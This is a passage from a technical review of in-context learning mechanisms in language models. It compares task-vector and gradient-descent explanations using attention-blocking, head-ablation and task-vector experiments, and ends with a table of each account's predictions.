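$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j + m_j), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if token } j \text{ is in a demonstration} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

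The softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of zero. The experimenter measures accuracy with $\ell$ set to each layer in turn. If a summary is complete by layer 14, blocking from layer 15 should not reduce accuracy. If every layer takes a gradient step that the answer depends on, blocking any of them should reduce it.

In LLaMA-7B, the examples stopped mattering at about layer 14 or 18 of 32, depending on the direction of translation, and the chat-trained version levelled off at about the same layers. The gradient descent account could still hold if the lower layers take all the steps and store the result in the query's hidden states. The result also doesn't show that one vector is enough, because the blocked model keeps the hidden states of all the query's tokens.

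A related comparison suggests that one token's state is often not enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, inserted task vectors both into zero-shot runs and into prompts that still contained the demonstrations. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Vector, no demonstrations | Vector, demonstrations present | Ordinary prompting |
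|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7 | 71.8 | 72.5 |
| GPT-J | 35.6 | 54.7 | 55.8 |

Having the demonstrations in the prompt added 18 or 19 points of accuracy beyond the vector alone. The upper layers may have attended to the demonstrations directly, or the query word, such as "Peru", may have taken in information from them in lower layers. Repeating the middle-column test with attention to the demonstrations blocked above the insertion layer would distinguish the two explanations. Accuracy would drop towards the first column's if the upper layers need the demonstrations, and stay near 72% in Llama 2 if they don't.

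Blocking can also do damage unrelated to learning. Language models tend to use the start of a text as an "attention sink", which absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Demonstrations usually come first, so blocking them can remove the sink. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* tested a different kind of block, which let each group of 50 demonstrations attend only to itself. Restoring access to the first group helped substantially, as did restoring access to neighbouring groups. A safer design would open the prompt with a neutral line that stays visible throughout.

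The test could also check another prediction of the whole-model claim. If the demonstrations' effect in each layer corresponds to that layer's fine-tuning update, then blocking attention from layer $\ell$ upwards should match a fine-tuned copy with its weights restored to their original values from layer $\ell$ upwards. The two accuracy curves should level off at the same layer. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison, or to have blocked attention layer by layer on tasks with meaningless labels. Direct reading is most likely on those tasks, since Gao and Gao found upper layers of Qwen3-4B that look up "foo" and "bar" in the demonstrations.

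### Function-vector heads against induction heads

The induction head is a well-known candidate mechanism for direct reading. When such a head processes a token that has appeared before, it attends to the token that followed the earlier appearance and raises that token's probability. After "Egypt → Cairo, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", it would favour "Cairo". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning beyond literal copying, in both small and large models.

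In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs Todd and colleagues summed to make function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured the head's attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first appearance. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' score, which measures how much a head's output helps the model recover the right answer when the labels in a prompt are shuffled.

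In seven models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. In the others, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the scores were related. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each kind of head while sparing the top heads of the other kind. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, which erases the output's information about the current prompt.

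On 19 tasks Yin and Steinhardt had not used for the scoring, removing function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy with ten demonstrations. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Earlier experiments, including those in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), had found larger effects. Yin and Steinhardt attribute these to heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads. They also point out that the 2022 work measured the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, rather than accuracy. Induction heads mattered more for that measure in most of their models.

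The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, while the induction score comes from random tokens. Evaluating on separate tasks reduces this bias but does not remove it, since most of those tasks came from the same collection. The tasks were also mostly familiar. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) identified separate groups of heads for recognising a task and learning one. The recognition heads moved the hidden state into the task's region, and the learning heads turned it towards the right label within that region. Heads that matter little for a familiar task such as naming capitals could therefore matter more when the labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar".

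Neither result shows how the heads compute their outputs, but Yin and Steinhardt's measurements over training offer a way to find out. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, and many function-vector heads began as induction heads. An experimenter could compute SimAM-delta, the more reliable of the attention scores, at the same checkpoints. If gradient descent produces function vectors, its resemblance to in-context learning should grow as the function-vector heads develop.

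### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong and colleagues proposed that an inserted task vector acts as a single demonstration, blended from the original ones. A linear model fitted to one demonstration $(x_1, y_1)$ by a gradient step from zero has the weight matrix $W = y_1 x_1^\top$ (up to a constant). This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of $y_1$. If a task runs both ways, $W$ must turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Both are then multiples of $y_1$, so $y = cx$. Applying $W$ twice to $x$ gives $c^2 x$, which must equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 or $-1$. A rank-one matrix therefore can't swap two arbitrary vectors.

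To test this on Llama-7B, they mixed examples of a task with examples of its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, in per cent:

| Task | One way, prompt | One way, vector | Both ways, prompt | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
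| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |

The case-swapping row is the most convincing, because the prompted model made no mistakes there, while the vector got the letter right and the case wrong about half the time. In the French row, many of the vector's errors come from the difficulty of the task itself. Antonyms also run both ways but were an exception, at 73% for the vector and 83% for the prompt. Dong and colleagues explain this as the negation case, but that requires the words' internal vectors to be close to exact opposites. The proof also covers only linear models, and a language model has many nonlinear layers above the insertion point.

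A task vector is only roughly equivalent to a single demonstration. In Llama-13B, a vector made from ten demonstrations scored 85.2% on grammar tasks, compared with 56.2% for one real demonstration, and 73.5% on translation, compared with 57.8%. The two were about equal on factual knowledge. A blend of ten examples seems to identify a task better than a typical single example.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors on a much wider range of tasks. They built 3,096 tasks from a public set of instructions and ran them on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 10. When they tested each layer on a sample of the tasks, the average grade for correctness was below 3 even at the best layer. Vectors did well on single-step tasks, such as putting a sentence in the imperative, and badly on tasks with several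 parts. For example, when the task was to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, the model with the vector repeated the list in different orders, while the prompted model labelled each item.

They then looked closely at one task with several parts, turning a car advertisement into a short record of colour, city and model. An ordinary task vector, inserted once before the answer, changed the probabilities of the right words by at most 0.01. They also inserted a fresh vector at each step, taken from the matching position in the last demonstration's answer:

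| Word to produce | No vector | One vector | A vector at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The colour vector came from a position followed by "green" in the demonstration, yet it made the model write "gray" for a gray car. It therefore carried an instruction to name the colour rather than the colour itself. The scores start at the second token of the answer, so they exclude any effect the single vector had on the first token.

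*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) found something similar when it trained vectors to replace demonstrations in Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images. One vector improved the model's choice among possible answers, but the model rarely produced an answer without a second vector that made answers more probable than other text.

These failures are evidence against the idea that one vector holds everything the demonstrations provide, but they aren't evidence for gradient descent, because a model can also swap cases or fill in a record by looking up information in the demonstrations. The vector account becomes harder to refute with each vector it allows. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes continuing disagreement over which activations count as task vectors, since researchers have taken them from hidden states,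 attention heads and feed-forward layers. A defender of the vector account can always propose another location, much as a defender of gradient descent can propose another recipe.

### Attempts to join the accounts

Dong and colleagues showed that a network can both form task vectors and take gradient steps. They analysed linear transformers trained on regression, with separate tokens for each input, arrow and label. At certain critical points of the training loss, the first layer joins each input to its label and writes a weighted mix of the demonstrations into each arrow token. The remaining layers then take gradient steps that use these mixes as additional demonstrations. The task vectors are therefore training data for gradient descent in this model, whereas the task vector in the one-weight model was the result of gradient descent.

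This is another existence claim. The mixes did not make the small networks more accurate, and Dong and colleagues could explain their usefulness only for training that randomly drops tokens. For real models, Dong and colleagues offer maps of information flow. In Llama, the last arrow in the prompt gathers information from all the labels at layer 12, just before the layer where inserting a vector works best. Wang, Li and colleagues had seen a similar flow in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and it doesn't require any gradient steps.

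Li, Liu and colleagues present their "state vector", the attention outputs at the last arrow in the lower layers, as a set of parameters trained by gradient descent. They justify this with the algebra of Dai and colleagues, which omits the softmax and assumes that value vectors are error signals. They treated the change in the state vector from one demonstration to the next as a gradient, then applied averaging and momentum, two techniques used in training. Averaging the vectors from the last seven arrows raised zero-shot accuracy in Llama 2 from 53.7% to 63.9%, and adding momentum raised it to 65.2%.

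Averaging reduces noise in any estimate, and adding momentum to the changes extends whatever trend they follow, so neither gain is specific to gradients. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced momentum with other standard optimisers, accuracy fell to 11.7% (Adagrad), 6.7% (Adam) and 0.8% (RMSprop), and they acknowledge a "discrepancy" between the state vector and parameters updated by gradient descent. They did not search the optimisers' settings thoroughly, so these results are only weak evidence against gradient descent. The paper uses the vocabulary of gradient descent but does not test the account. A test would compare each change in the state vector with the effect of a real gradient step on the same demonstration.

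A study by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, comes closer to a test. They found that a function vector from several demonstrations is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors from the individual ones. A full-batch gradient is also a sum over examples, so this result fits both accounts. The accounts differ over what earlier demonstrations should change. In the gradient descent construction, earlier demonstrations should change the value vectors, which hold the errors that shrink as the model learns. In the experiments, they mainly changed how much attention later demonstrations received, with more going to the informative ones. For example, "2 → 4" fits both doubling and squaring, while "3 → 9" fits only squaring and should get more weight. Effects through the values were less consistent. This looks more like weighting examples by how informative they are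 than like correcting errors, although the study did not set out to test gradient descent.

### What each account predicts

Some rows of the table below need a version of gradient descent, because the predictions depend on it.

| Test | Task vector account | Gradient descent account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | A clearer summary, then little further gain | Continued gains, especially on new tasks | Pan and colleagues: accuracy rose with meaningless labels and stayed flat with random ones |
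| Order | No prediction without a theory of how the summary forms | No effect for full-batch; later examples count for more in SGD with large steps | Dong and colleagues: later demonstrations contributed more to the vector |
| Wrong labels | Little harm if the prompt still identifies a known task | Answers move towards the given labels, most where the model was most wrong | Min and colleagues: GPT-J lost nearly 10 points with every label wrong, but still beat zero-shot |
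| New mappings | Hard, unless a vector can encode a mapping absent from pretraining | Learnable, given large enough steps | Gao and Gao: Qwen3-4B learned arbitrary labels by looking them up in the demonstrations |
| Attention blocked in upper layers | No loss once the summary has formed | Loss at each blocked layer, if every layer takes a step; none if only lower layers do | Sia and colleagues: no loss above layer 14 or 18 of 32 in LLaMA-7B, on translation |

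The evidence comes from different models and tasks, so no single model has been given all five tests. The result in the row on new mappings is the hardest to reconcile with either account, because a lookup explains it without a compact summary or an error signal. Running the blocking test on that task, in the same model, would show whether the lookup happens once and leaves a summary, or continues up to the layers that produce the answer.
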